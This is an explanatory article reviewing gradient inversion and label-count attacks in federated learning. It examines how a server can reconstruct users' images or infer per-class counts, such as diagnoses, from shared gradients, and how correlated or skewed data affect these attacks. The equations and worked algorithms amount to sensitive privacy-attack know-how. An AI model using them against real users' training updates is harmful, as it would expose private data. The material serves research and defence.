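# Privacy leakage from gradients in federated learning when a user's data are correlated or differ from other users' data

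## Federated learning, shared gradients and two common assumptions

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on their owners' devices. For example, a company that wants to improve a photo-sorting model sends the current version to its users' phones. Each phone computes how the model should change to fit the photos stored there, and sends only those changes to the company's server. The changes still contain information about the photos, and since 2019 researchers have shown that a server can, under some conditions, rebuild the photos from them. They call this gradient inversion.

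Whether gradient inversion works depends partly on how the photos relate to one another. A phone might train on twenty pictures from a birthday party, all of the same child in the same room. Researchers mostly test gradient inversion on pictures picked at random from a public benchmark such as ImageNet, which sorts its images into a thousand classes. Twenty of those might show a fish, an owl, a snake and seventeen other unrelated things. An attack that does well on them may rely on properties that the birthday pictures lack.

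### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and suggested, as one use, a model that predicts which photos on a phone its user will look at again or share. In each round of training, the server picks a random fraction of the users and sends them the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each chosen phone runs the model on its own records, measures the error and computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. The phone then steps in the opposite direction to the gradient, because that reduces the error most quickly. The server combines what the phones send back, updates the model and starts the next round.

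A phone computes its gradient over a batch, a group of records whose individual gradients it averages. For a batch of B records with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, parameters $w$ and error function $\ell$, the batch gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_w\, \ell(x_i, y_i; w).$$

The server receives only the average $g$, not its separate terms, so an attacker who wants to recover one photo must undo the averaging or bypass it.

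McMahan and colleagues described two versions of the procedure. In FedSGD, the phone treats all its local data as one batch and sends a single gradient. In FedAvg, it splits the data into smaller batches, adjusts its copy of the model after each one, goes through the data several times and sends the updated model. A phone with 500 photos, batches of 50 and five passes takes 50 steps before it sends anything. Subtracting the old model from the new one gives the server only the net change over all 50 steps. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that this makes inversion considerably harder, yet attack papers often assume FedSGD. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, noting that the typical test has a user put all the private data into one batch and take one step.

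McMahan and colleagues recognised that updates could expose a user's data. In a footnote they observed that if a model's inputs are simple word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected the summed gradients of a large image network to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible".

In most of this work, the attacker is the server. A passive, or honest-but-curious, server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) specifies that such a server may store and process each user's updates separately, but may not change the model's architecture to suit the attack or send out parameters that do not represent the real shared model. An active server tampers with the architecture or parameters in these ways. Active attacks recover more, but Du and colleagues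 regard them as unrealistic because users' devices can easily detect the tampering. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many users' updates.

### Gradient matching and how researchers score it

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) set out the standard form of the attack. The attacker starts with dummy images of random noise and dummy labels, computes the gradient they would produce on the shared model, and measures its distance from the gradient the user sent. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the dummy images to reduce that distance, keeping the model fixed. If the two gradients match, the dummy images usually resemble the private ones. Zhu and colleagues recovered batches of up to eight small images, using networks they had modified to make the optimisation smooth.

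Geiping and colleagues changed the distance and added a preference for natural-looking pictures. Their objective is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x,y),\, g\rangle}{\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x,y)\|\;\|g\|} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $x$ is the batch of dummy images, $y$ their labels, $\mathcal{L}$ the average error over the batch and $g$ the observed gradient. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the first part falls to zero when they point the same way. TV stands for total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. Speckled noise has a high total variation and most photographs a low one, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours smooth images. Later attacks add further terms, but Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in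 Federated Learning*, note that the core objective has stayed essentially unchanged since 2019.

Two scores for comparing a reconstruction with the original image appear throughout this literature. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and higher values mean a closer match. LPIPS tracks perceived appearance by comparing a neural network's representations of the two images, and a lower score is better. The two can rank reconstructions differently. Geiping and colleagues reported a mean PSNR of 19.83 for reconstructions from an untrained network and 13.95 from a trained one, but the trained network's reconstructions looked better.

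Both scores compare a reconstruction with a single original, so they are harder to interpret when a batch contains near-duplicates. If the batch is twenty portraits of one child, a blurred blend of all twenty could score tolerably against each portrait even though the attacker has not recovered any actual photo. The attack may still have succeeded if the attacker only wanted a recognisable face.

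### Three things that "non-IID" runs together

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every record is drawn independently from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues expected federated data not to be IID, because a user's records reflect that user. Researchers now use "non-IID" for almost any departure from this definition, including at least three situations that affect an attacker differently.

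A batch is class-skewed when one or a few classes supply most of its records. For example, twenty photos of different dogs, taken by twenty strangers, form a class-skewed batch if they are all labelled "dog". A batch is correlated when its records resemble one another, even if their labels differ. In a dataset for recognising household objects, photos from one birthday party might be labelled "cake", "balloon" and "chair" but all show the same child, wallpaper and light. Heterogeneity across users is a property of the population, and means that different users' data follow different distributions. For example, two people may write every digit equally often but with different slant and stroke width.

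The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes federated data as drawn in two stages, first a user and then a record from that user's own distribution. This helps show why correlation within a batch gets confused with difference between users. Twenty photos drawn independently from one phone's distribution can look far more alike than twenty drawn from the whole population, because that phone's distribution is narrow. Resemblance within a batch therefore often accompanies difference between users, but a phone with an ordinary photo library will also produce a correlated batch if the batch is a burst of video frames.

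Most of the survey's taxonomy concerns differences between users in how common each class is, what a class looks like, which label people give the same thing, and how much data they hold. The survey covers dependence within one device in a short paragraph, which gives consecutive video frames as an example and says that local shuffling can generally resolve it. This is reasonable advice for training, but it helps less with privacy. Shuffling a long and varied library does scatter neighbouring frames over different batches. But under FedSGD the whole local dataset is one batch, so its order makes no difference, and shuffling can't add variety to the data on a phone that holds only pictures of one child.

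### How experimenters simulate skew

Real federated data are hard to obtain, for the same reasons that make federated learning attractive, so researchers usually take a benchmark and divide it among imaginary users. The common recipe uses a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves sets of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They created 100 users with 500 training images each. For each user they drew class proportions

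$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ gives the overall class proportions, here one tenth each, and then gave the user images in the proportions $q$. The parameter alpha controls how alike the users are. As alpha grows very large, every user's proportions approach $p$. As it approaches zero, each user ends up with a single class.

With ten equally common classes, two records in a batch drawn at random from one user's data share a class with probability $(1+\alpha/10)/(1+\alpha)$. This is about 11% at $\alpha = 100$, close to the 10% of an even split. It rises to 70% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 96% at $\alpha = 0.05$.

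The same alpha can describe quite different batches, so a reader comparing papers needs to know which convention each one uses. Hsu and colleagues divide alpha among the classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full weight alpha. That paper calls alpha = 0.5 severe heterogeneity, but under its convention, with ten classes, the chance that two of a user's records have the same class is only 25%.

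Under either convention, the Dirichlet recipe reproduces class skew but not close resemblance among a user's images. It sets the user's class proportions, then fills each class with images drawn independently from the benchmark. A user at the extreme end of the scale gets pictures of 500 more or less unrelated dogs, with different owners, cameras and backgrounds. Near-duplicates turn up only by accident. Dog pictures also don't differ systematically from user to user, since all users draw on the same pool. Hsu and colleagues stated that they assumed independent draws from differing local distributions. The assumption did little harm for their purpose, which was to study how skew affects a model's accuracy. The same group's *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) kept the independent draws for its synthetic CIFAR users.

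The gap matters more when researchers use the same recipe to study privacy. *SVDefense* (2025), a paper on defending against gradient inversion, described the effect of non-IID data on such attacks as unexplored. That was an overstatement, since Guo and colleagues had already tested batches with repeated labels. But the simulation in *SVDefense* varied only the balance of classes, in batches of ten handwritten digits.

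### Where the two assumptions came from

Geiping and colleagues assume in their objective that the labels $y$ are known. Zhu and colleagues had searched for labels and images together, but often recovered the wrong labels. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed that an attacker can read a single record's label directly from its gradient, because in the last layer of a classifier the gradient for the correct class has the opposite sign to all the others. This rule identified the correct label every time on three datasets, compared with 79% to 90% of the time for the joint search. As they acknowledged, it works only if the attacker has a separate gradient for every record.

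In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to whole batches with an attack called GradInversion, which introduced the assumption of distinct classes. The attack ranks the classes by how strongly negative a signal each leaves in the averaged gradient, then selects as many of the top classes as there are records in the batch. They wrote that this rule "assumes non-repeating labels in the batch", an assumption that generally holds when the batch is random and has far fewer records than ImageNet's thousand classes.

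Labels in a small batch usually don't repeat. Eight random draws from a thousand equally common classes are all different about 97% of the time, but this falls to about 32% for 48 draws, the largest batch size Yin and colleagues used. A single repeat does little harm, perhaps causing one wrong label. But if all twenty birthday photos are labelled "child", at most one of the rule's answers can be correct, because it must return twenty different classes.

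Researchers still tend to test attacks on data in which every label is different, even when they know about the problem. Guo and colleagues examined repeated labels separately, but their evaluation used subsets of 64 images, and in the subsets from three of their four datasets no label occurs twice. One of those datasets consists of celebrity faces labelled by person, so the test contains 64 different people, whereas a family's phone would hold many photos of a few people.

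The assumption that records are independent has a different origin. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gradient of a fully connected layer, one in which every input feeds every output, is a weighted mixture of the batch's inputs. The attack separates them with independent component analysis, a signal-processing method that assumes the original signals are statistically independent. The paper states that the source images are "independently chosen and thus their values are uncorrelated". The experiments met this condition by sampling batches from a benchmark's test images, and on those the attack scaled to batches of 1,024.

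Kariyappa and colleagues criticised the earlier label rule because it fails when two inputs share a class. Their own separation step uses no labels, so in principle it avoids that restriction. However, it assumes that the inputs in a batch are statistically independent, and a burst of photos of one child severely violates that assumption.

### How generous assumptions flattered early results

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) re-examined the attack of Geiping and colleagues, then among the strongest, and found that it relied on two pieces of information that a real server might lack.

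One assumption was that the attacker knows the private labels. The other concerned batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales internal signals using their mean and variance over the current batch. The published code gave the attacker the exact means and variances of the private batch, which users have no need to share. When Huang and colleagues made the attacker estimate them, reconstructions of sixteen small CIFAR-10 images lost detail, and the reconstruction of a single high-resolution ImageNet image became unrecognisable.

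Withholding the labels from the attacker also made reconstruction worse. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so any batch of more than ten images must repeat a class. Huang and colleagues noted that existing rules for inferring labels could not determine how many images belonged to a repeated class, or which ones. In their example, a batch of sixteen images was reconstructed less well when the attacker had to find the labels and images together. One batch is weak evidence of the effect's size, and they had deliberately given the attacker the hardest version of the task.

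The results had been inflated, but the attacks did recover some private information. When the attacker had both pieces of information and no defence was in place, the average LPIPS was 0.19 for a single image and 0.45 for batches of sixteen. The best-recovered image in those batches still reached 0.18, so an average over a batch can hide one badly exposed record. Part of what the attacker was assumed to know has also turned out to be less unrealistic than it looked. Valadi and colleagues showed that where users share their running averages for batch normalisation, as some systems require, the server can work out the exact values for the latest batch.

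Valadi and colleagues conclude that a passive server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised networks, even if it uses that stronger attack, knows all the labels and the batch is a single image. Their conclusion applies to gradient matching on vision models and does not cover attacks that use a generative model trained on similar data. It also concerns only the recovery of images, and an update might reveal other information.

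Both overestimating and underestimating privacy leakage can cause harm. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project went no further.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

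Some of the evidence on correlated batches is mathematical. A proof covers every batch that meets its conditions, including untested ones, but it doesn't show how often real batches meet them. For example, Guo and colleagues prove a bound on reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and the image size. The proof requires the matching objective to be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is generally not true for deep networks. The bound also has no explicit term for how similar the records are.

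Controlled experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. A researcher can keep the network, image size and batch size fixed, replace four images of different classes with four of the same class, and attribute the change in score to the replacement. With benchmark images, however, this changes the class skew but makes the images only slightly more alike, so a result from images of four unrelated dogs may understate or overstate the leakage from four frames of one dog.

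Samples from one person's video, sensor recordings or location traces resemble one another, unlike samples in benchmarks. They are also unevenly spread across classes and differ from other people's samples, so when an attack does better or worse on them, one cannot tell from the score alone which of these three properties is responsible.

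## Analysis and tests: recovering labels when classes repeat in a batch

Yin and colleagues' rule for reading labels from a gradient lists each class at most once. The gradient still contains the number of photos in each class, and since 2021 researchers have published several ways to extract it. These methods only count labels, but correct labels also help an attacker reconstruct the photos afterward.

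### How the last layer reveals label counts

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$. Here $a$ is the network's internal representation of the record, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute, $w_k$ is a list of weights, and $b_k$ is a single number called the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy, the usual error function for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

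$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

As $z_k$ rises, the second term grows at the rate $p_k$. The first term falls at the rate 1 if $k$ is the correct class and otherwise stays the same. The bias $b_k$ feeds straight into $z_k$, so the error changes with it at the same rate. Averaging over the batch gives the bias gradient for class $k$,

$$g_k = \bar p_k - \frac{n_k}{B},$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the mean probability that the model assigns to class $k$ over the batch and $n_k$ is the number of records that belong to it. This equation is exact for any mix of classes and however much the records resemble one another.

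With a single record, the gradient is negative for the correct class ($p_k - 1$) and positive for every other class ($p_k$), so Zhao and colleagues could read the label from the signs alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues observe in *CGIR* that the signs follow the same pattern when a batch holds many records of only one class. A sign rule can therefore easily recover the label from a batch of twenty birthday photos all labelled "child".

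Labels are harder to recover when a batch has one common class and one rare class. Suppose a model with three classes gives each a probability of one third because it is untrained, and a batch of four records has the labels 0, 0, 0 and 1.

| Class | Records | Share of batch | Mean prediction | Gradient | $B(\bar p_k - g_k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.333 | −0.417 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | +0.083 | 1 |
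| 2 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.333 | +0.333 | 0 |

Only class 0 has a negative gradient, so a sign rule misses class 1. Yin and colleagues' rule would have to return four different classes when only three exist. With a thousand classes, it would return classes 0 and 1 plus two that are not in the batch. Rearranging the equation for $g_k$, as in the last column, recovers all three counts.

A sign rule misses a class that is present whenever the model's average prediction for the class, $\bar p_k$, exceeds the class's share of the batch, $n_k/B$. For an untrained model with a thousand classes, the threshold is a thousandth of the batch, so one record is enough to avoid a miss in any batch smaller than 1,000. With ten classes, the threshold is a tenth of the batch, so in a batch of 64 the rule misses any class with six or fewer records. Class skew makes such misses more common because a dominant class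 leaves fewer records for the others.

Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, ran 1,000 trials on handwritten digits with randomly initialised networks and batches of 2 to 128 records. No class absent from the batch had a negative gradient, but 18% of the gradients for classes in the batch were positive.

### Estimating what the model predicted

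The server receives $g_k$ and usually knows $B$, but it cannot observe $\bar p_k$, which depends on the private records. If it uses an estimate $\hat p_k$ instead, the error in its count is

$$\hat n_k - n_k = B(\hat p_k - \bar p_k).$$

To round to the right whole number, the server must estimate a class's share of the batch to within $1/(2B)$. That allows an error of 2.5 percentage points for a batch of 20, but only about 0.1 for a batch of 512. The error in the share does not grow in proportion to $B$, so a server that miscounts a large batch may still get its rough composition right.

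An untrained model predicts nearly the same thing for every image, so $\bar p_k$ is easy to estimate, but a trained model's predictions depend on the labels the attacker wants to find. Suppose a trained model gives 90% to the correct class and 5% to each of the others for the same four records. The gradients shrink to −0.0625, +0.0125 and +0.05. An attacker who still assumed uniform predictions would estimate counts of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, and wrongly conclude that the batch was nearly balanced. Averaging the model's predictions over a balanced set of similar images would lead to the same mistake, since that average is also one third for each class.

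The attacker can do better by estimating predictions separately for each true class. Let $S_{ck}$ be the average probability that the model gives to class $k$ when the record belongs to class $c$. Then

$$g_k \approx \sum_c \frac{n_c}{B} S_{ck} - \frac{n_k}{B},$$

which supplies one linear equation per class, with the counts as unknowns. In the example, it simplifies to $g_k = 0.05 - 0.15\, n_k/B$, and solving it returns 3, 1 and 0 again.

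The factor of 0.15 helps explain why accurate models are harder to attack. Dividing by it makes any error in the gradient almost seven times as large in the estimated share. If the model gave 99% to the correct class and 0.5% to each of the others, the same error would become about 67 times as large.

### Counting labels on an untrained model

Wainakh and colleagues' attack, Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG), uses the last layer's weights instead of its biases. It adds up the weight gradients that belong to class $k$ and treats the total as

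$$G_k \approx m\, n_k + s_k.$$

The "impact" $m$ is the change one record causes, a negative number that is roughly the same for every class. The "offset" $s_k$ comes from the probability the model mistakenly gives to class $k$. The equation with these two terms is the bias equation multiplied by the summed activations $a$, assuming this sum is similar for all records.

LLG first lists each class with a negative total once and subtracts one impact from each of those totals. It then subtracts the offsets. Next, it repeatedly adds the class with the most negative total to the list and subtracts another impact from that total, until the list is as long as the batch. A class can appear many times. Wainakh and colleagues found that, after the offsets were subtracted, the correlation between the totals and the true counts was above 0.99 in absolute value.

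The tests covered three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with only the gradients estimates the impact from the negative totals and ignores the offsets. An attacker who also has the model can estimate both by assigning labels to blank or random images and running them through a copy of the model. The strongest attacker uses real images of the same classes instead, in a version called LLG+.

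The main tests used skewed batches, in which half the records came from one class, a quarter from another and the rest from random classes. The data were handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-100 images from 100 classes, and celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. With FedSGD, an untrained network and batches of up to 128 records, LLG+ identified more than 98% of labels correctly. The two weaker versions identified between about 75% and 100%. Wainakh and colleagues found very little difference in results between these batches and randomly drawn ones, so LLG does not depend on an even mix of classes.

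An attacker can also estimate the predictions without any outside images. *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023) introduced iLRG, which uses only the final layer's gradient. Dividing a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a rough average of the internal representations of that class's records. Passing this average through the last layer gives approximate predicted probabilities for those records. The attack then sets up linear equations relating the gradients and probabilities to the number of records in each class. It solves them with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a standard way to find the best fit when a system has no unique exact solution.

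In most tests, on three image datasets and four kinds of network, iLRG was over 99% accurate in identifying which classes were present and over 96% accurate in counting the records in each. It worked on batches as large as 4,096 records. These batches contained several records per class, but the results don't show how accurate iLRG is when one class dominates a batch. Other researchers later tested this in experiments described below.

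CGIR's label step stays closer to the original sign rule. Xu and colleagues designed it for non-IID users, whose batches often repeat labels. The last layer's weight gradient is a table with one row per class and one column per internal feature. Their algorithm finds the column containing the table's most negative entry and lists every class whose entry in that column is negative. It then deletes the column and repeats until it has $B$ labels.

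The algorithm can list a class more than once, but how often depends on the number of columns with negative entries for that class, which may differ from its number of records. For example, a batch might have 16 records, 12 from class A and four from class B, and an untrained model might predict each of ten possible classes with a probability of 10%. If the records activate the features about equally, both classes have negative entries in every column, because their shares of the batch, 75% and 25%, exceed 10%. The algorithm would then list A and B once per column and stop at eight of each, identifying the right classes but missing that A has three times as many records as B.

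Xu and colleagues tested CGIR with 100 simulated users and Dirichlet parameters of 0.9 and 1.5. If the parameter applies in full to each of ten classes, two records from the same user share a class only 19% or 16% of the time, respectively, which is fairly mild skew. They scored the reconstructed images but did not report label accuracy separately, so their results don't show how well the label counting works.

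### Trained models and several local steps

LLG becomes less accurate as the model learns. Wainakh and colleagues trained a digit classifier across 750 users, each with 80 unevenly distributed images, and attacked one user's batch of eight in each round. As the classifier approached 93% accuracy, LLG and LLG+ still recovered more than 60% of labels, compared with about 32% for random guessing. With FedAvg, the attacks recovered a smaller share of labels even when the model was untrained. After ten local batches, success rates for the versions of LLG ranged from 55% to 90%.

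FedAvg makes labels harder to recover because the model changes with each local step, and the update does not show the server which predictions produced each part of it. Skewed data make this worse. If a phone trains repeatedly on pictures of one class, its local model soon favours that class, and predictions from the original model no longer fit the later steps.

Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, designed an attack called RLU to track this change. The server uses a small set of labelled images, 100 per class in most of the experiments, to estimate the probability that the model confuses each class with each other class. These probabilities correspond to $S_{ck}$ above. To estimate them, Chen and Vikalo assume that the scores for each class follow a normal distribution and draw simulated scores from it. For a single local step, RLU uses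 least squares to find the class shares that best fit the update, requiring the shares to be non-negative and sum to one.

When the user trains for several steps, RLU starts with a guess at the label counts and simulates how local training on such a batch would change the model's predictions. It then compares the simulated result with the model the user sent back. If the returned model predicts a class more strongly than the simulated one, the attack raises its guess for that class and repeats the simulation. Five rounds of correction were enough in the experiments. The server must know the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local epochs, which is plausible if it coordinates the training.

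Chen and Vikalo varied the skew by dividing CIFAR-10 among ten users with a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller alpha means more skew. The figures below are the percentages of individual labels that each attack recovered from an untrained model after ten local epochs.

| Dirichlet alpha | LLG+ | iLRG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.6 | 44.9 | 96.1 |
| 0.1 | 83.1 | 63.0 | 94.7 |
| 0.5 | 88.2 | 71.5 | 94.4 |
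| 1 | 90.5 | 76.6 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 94.1 | 82.0 | 93.1 |

The older methods did clearly worse on skewed data, probably in large part because of repeated local training. At alpha = 0.5, iLRG recovered 97.9% of CIFAR-10 labels after one local epoch and about 72% after ten. RLU, which models the drift during local training, did slightly better as the skew increased. The three attacks were tested on the same users, so iLRG's low scores reflect how it estimates predictions more than any protection from skew.

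RLU also recovered a smaller share of labels from trained models. It recovered about 80% when the model's accuracy had reached 80%. At 90% training accuracy, its recovery rate was still 16 to 24 percentage points higher than iLRG's on three datasets. Chen and Vikalo attribute the general decline to an accurate model's small updates, which make the estimate sensitive to noise, as in the 67-fold example above.

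Other training choices can make some methods fail. LLG requires the activations $a$ to be non-negative, because a negative activation reverses the sign of a weight gradient. When Chen and Vikalo replaced the common ReLU activation with tanh, which can be negative, LLG+ fell from 98% to 6% on house numbers, while RLU stayed at 100%. *Harmful Bias* avoids the problem with an attack on the bias gradients, which don't involve $a$.

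Standard methods also rely on each record having exactly one label. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, point out that researchers had tested earlier attacks only under this condition. Some training methods, such as label smoothing, break it. Label smoothing might give the correct class a target of 0.91 and each of nine wrong classes 0.01. If the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.002, that class's gradient is −0.008, and a sign rule wrongly identifies that class as present.

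### How the mix of classes affects the count

*GDBR* (Zhang and Chow, 2024) tests one attack on several class mixes. The attack targets systems that encrypt only the last layer's gradient to keep labels private. It recovers the missing gradient from an earlier layer. For a ReLU unit, the sum of each weight multiplied by its gradient equals the unit's output multiplied by the gradient of that output. The server can compute this sum and divide it by an estimate of the unit's output to get the output's gradient. It then uses the weights of the later layers to work forward to the class scores.

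GDBR then uses the equation from the three-class example, $n_k = B(\bar p_k - g_k)$, and finds the nearest non-negative whole numbers that add up to $B$. It estimates $\bar p_k$ and the unit's output from 1,000 images spread evenly over the classes. Zhang and Chow tested the attack on an untrained model with 64 records per batch and averaged 20 runs. The table gives their accuracy for individual labels, in percent. "Subset" means the batches they call subclassed.

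| Class mix | MNIST (LeNet) | SVHN (AlexNet) | CIFAR-10 (VGG11) | CIFAR-100 (ResNet18) | ImageNet (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 88.5 | 97.0 |
| Single class | 86.3 | 81.7 | 89.6 | 94.3 | 98.8 |
| Subset | 85.0 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Imbalanced | 93.5 | 90.1 | 97.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |

These percentages are stricter than the share of labels recovered correctly. Zhang and Chow divide the number of correct labels by the combined size of the true and recovered lists, counting each matched pair once. Five wrong labels out of 64 therefore give a score of 85.5%, although 92% of the labels are right.

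Zhang and Chow write that single-class batches tend to give the highest accuracy, and suggest that this is because records of one class vary less, which makes the model's features and predictions easier to estimate. Their table only partly supports this. Single-class batches scored highest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but imbalanced batches did better on the other three datasets, and on SVHN single-class batches scored lower than random ones. Averaged over the five datasets, the scores are about 87% for random batches, 90% for single-class batches and 92% for imbalanced ones. These results are evidence against the idea that skew protects labels, but they don't show that lower variation is the cause. The rounding step may also favour concentrated batches, since it correctly turns negative estimates for absent classes into zeros.

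Zhang and Chow call the server in these experiments semi-honest, but it chooses positive starting weights for the last layers and, in the ResNets, replaces a pooling layer with one that suits the attack. This gives it more power than a passive server and makes it active by Geiping and colleagues' definition. In a separate test, the attack did only slightly worse with the default starting weights.

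In a revision that cites work from 2025, Zhang and Chow added tests on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Accuracy for individual labels was 53% to 70% when the attacker had suitable images. In tests where the user took several local steps, accuracy after four steps was still 62% to 66% on handwritten digits but 10% to 26% on house numbers.

They emphasise that GDBR could still identify which classes were present in these multi-step tests, with scores from 64.5% to 98.5%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each step used 32 records from a ten-class dataset. If the user drew those records at random, nearly every class would appear, so an attacker who always answered "all ten classes" would do very well without looking at the gradient.

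All of these experiments used benchmark images, so they varied the class skew but barely tested records that closely resemble each other. Resemblance could matter on a trained model, because the attacker relies on typical predictions for each class. In the earlier example of four records with labels 0, 0, 0 and 1, the three records of class 0 might be near-duplicates in odd lighting, to which the model gives only 60% for class 0 and 35% for class 1. An attacker who expected the usual 90% and 5%, and applied RLU's limits on the shares, would then report four records of class 0 and miss class 1. Such deviations would partly cancel out if the records were unrelated, but near-duplicates all deviate in the same direction, however many photos the batch holds.

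This also limits what we can conclude from Zhang and Chow's explanation. Similar photos do produce similar features, as their method assumes, but the attacker estimates those features from a balanced set of other images. If the child's photos are all unusual in the same way, the estimate can be equally wrong for all of them. The problem should be small on an untrained model, because its predictions barely depend on the image.

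### What a skewed count discloses

Label counts can be sensitive even if the attacker never sees a record. Wainakh and colleagues give the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose disease, with patients' diagnoses as the labels. A count from one hospital's update could reveal how many of its recent patients had a particular condition.

An attacker learns more about individuals when the label count is skewed. Suppose the attacker knows that a batch contains 20 scans, each from a different patient, and that a certain patient's scan is among them. If ten patients are healthy and ten are ill, the attacker can estimate a 50% chance that this patient is ill. If 19 are ill, the chance is 95%, and if all 20 are, the attacker knows the diagnosis. Small counting errors would not change this much, since an estimate of 18 instead of 19 would still give a 90% chance.

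If the server sees only the sum of many hospitals' updates, the same equation gives a count for the whole group, which is harder to tie to one patient. But Wainakh and colleagues note that medical data sometimes come directly from patients' phones. All the records in a phone's batch may then belong to one person, in which case a count of 20 for a single disease reveals that person's diagnosis.

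## Analysis: separating images that resemble one another

To recover the photos in a batch as well as its labels, an attacker has to separate the photos from a sum of all of them. Kariyappa and colleagues' Cocktail Party Attack does this by searching for a set of images that are unlike one another, so it works less well when the true photos are alike.

### The gradient as a mixture

Each unit $k$ in a fully connected layer computes $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ from its input $x$. For record $i$, let $\delta_{ki}$ be the rate at which that record's error changes with $z_k$, known as the error signal. By the chain rule, the gradient of the error with respect to the weights $w_k$ is $\delta_{ki}x_i$, which is simply the input multiplied by one number. Averaging over the batch gives

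$$G_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta_{ki}\, x_i.$$

Writing the gradients of all the units as the rows of a matrix $G$, and the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, turns this into

$$G = AX, \qquad A_{ki} = \delta_{ki}/B.$$

Suppose a batch holds two photos and the layer has two units, whose gradients are $0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $-0.2x_1 + 0.4x_2$. A server that knew the four coefficients could solve for both photos. But it receives only $G$, and many pairs of coefficients $A$ and photos $X$ have $G$ as their product.

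The attack is named after the cocktail party problem, a standard problem in signal processing. Several people talk at a party, several microphones each record a different blend of their voices, and a listener tries to recover each voice without knowing how the voices were blended. In the attack, the photos correspond to the voices and the units to the microphones. The attacker needs at least as many units as photos, just as the listener needs at least as many microphones as voices.

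### How the Cocktail Party Attack works

The attack looks for an unmixing matrix $U$ such that $UG$ reproduces the photos. It first centres each row of $G$ around zero, then whitens the rows by recombining them into uncorrelated signals with equal variance.

Whitening can't separate the images on its own, because infinitely many rotations turn one set of uncorrelated signals into another. *Diffuse source separation in CMB observations*, a text on separating the sources of radiation in maps of the cosmic microwave background, notes that requiring zero correlation between every pair of $n$ signals gives $n(n-1)/2$ conditions, too few to determine the $n^2$ entries of $U$. For 64 photos, that is 2,016 conditions for 4,096 unknowns.

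The attack therefore adds three preferences:

- **Non-Gaussianity.** A sum of many independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. The attack favours outputs whose pixel values are far from a bell curve, since these are less likely to be mixtures.
- **Independence.** The attack penalises pairs of rows of $U$ that point in similar directions, using the average of $\exp(T\,|\cos(u_i,u_j)|)$ over all pairs. After whitening, the cosine between two rows equals the correlation between the two images they produce. The term thus discourages correlation, which is a weaker requirement than full statistical independence.
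- **An image prior.** Total variation steers the search towards smooth pictures, as it does in gradient matching.

The result may be a photographic negative, since the method cannot determine signs, but an attacker can easily spot and reverse this.

Most image networks start with convolutional layers, to which the mixture equation doesn't apply in this form. In those networks the attack targets the first fully connected layer, whose inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that the convolutional layers compute from each photo. Smoothness isn't a meaningful property of an embedding, so the attack instead favors outputs with many zeros and with nonzero entries of the same sign, as embeddings have after a ReLU activation. It then searches for an image whose embedding points in the same direction as the recovered one. This search can also include gradient matching.

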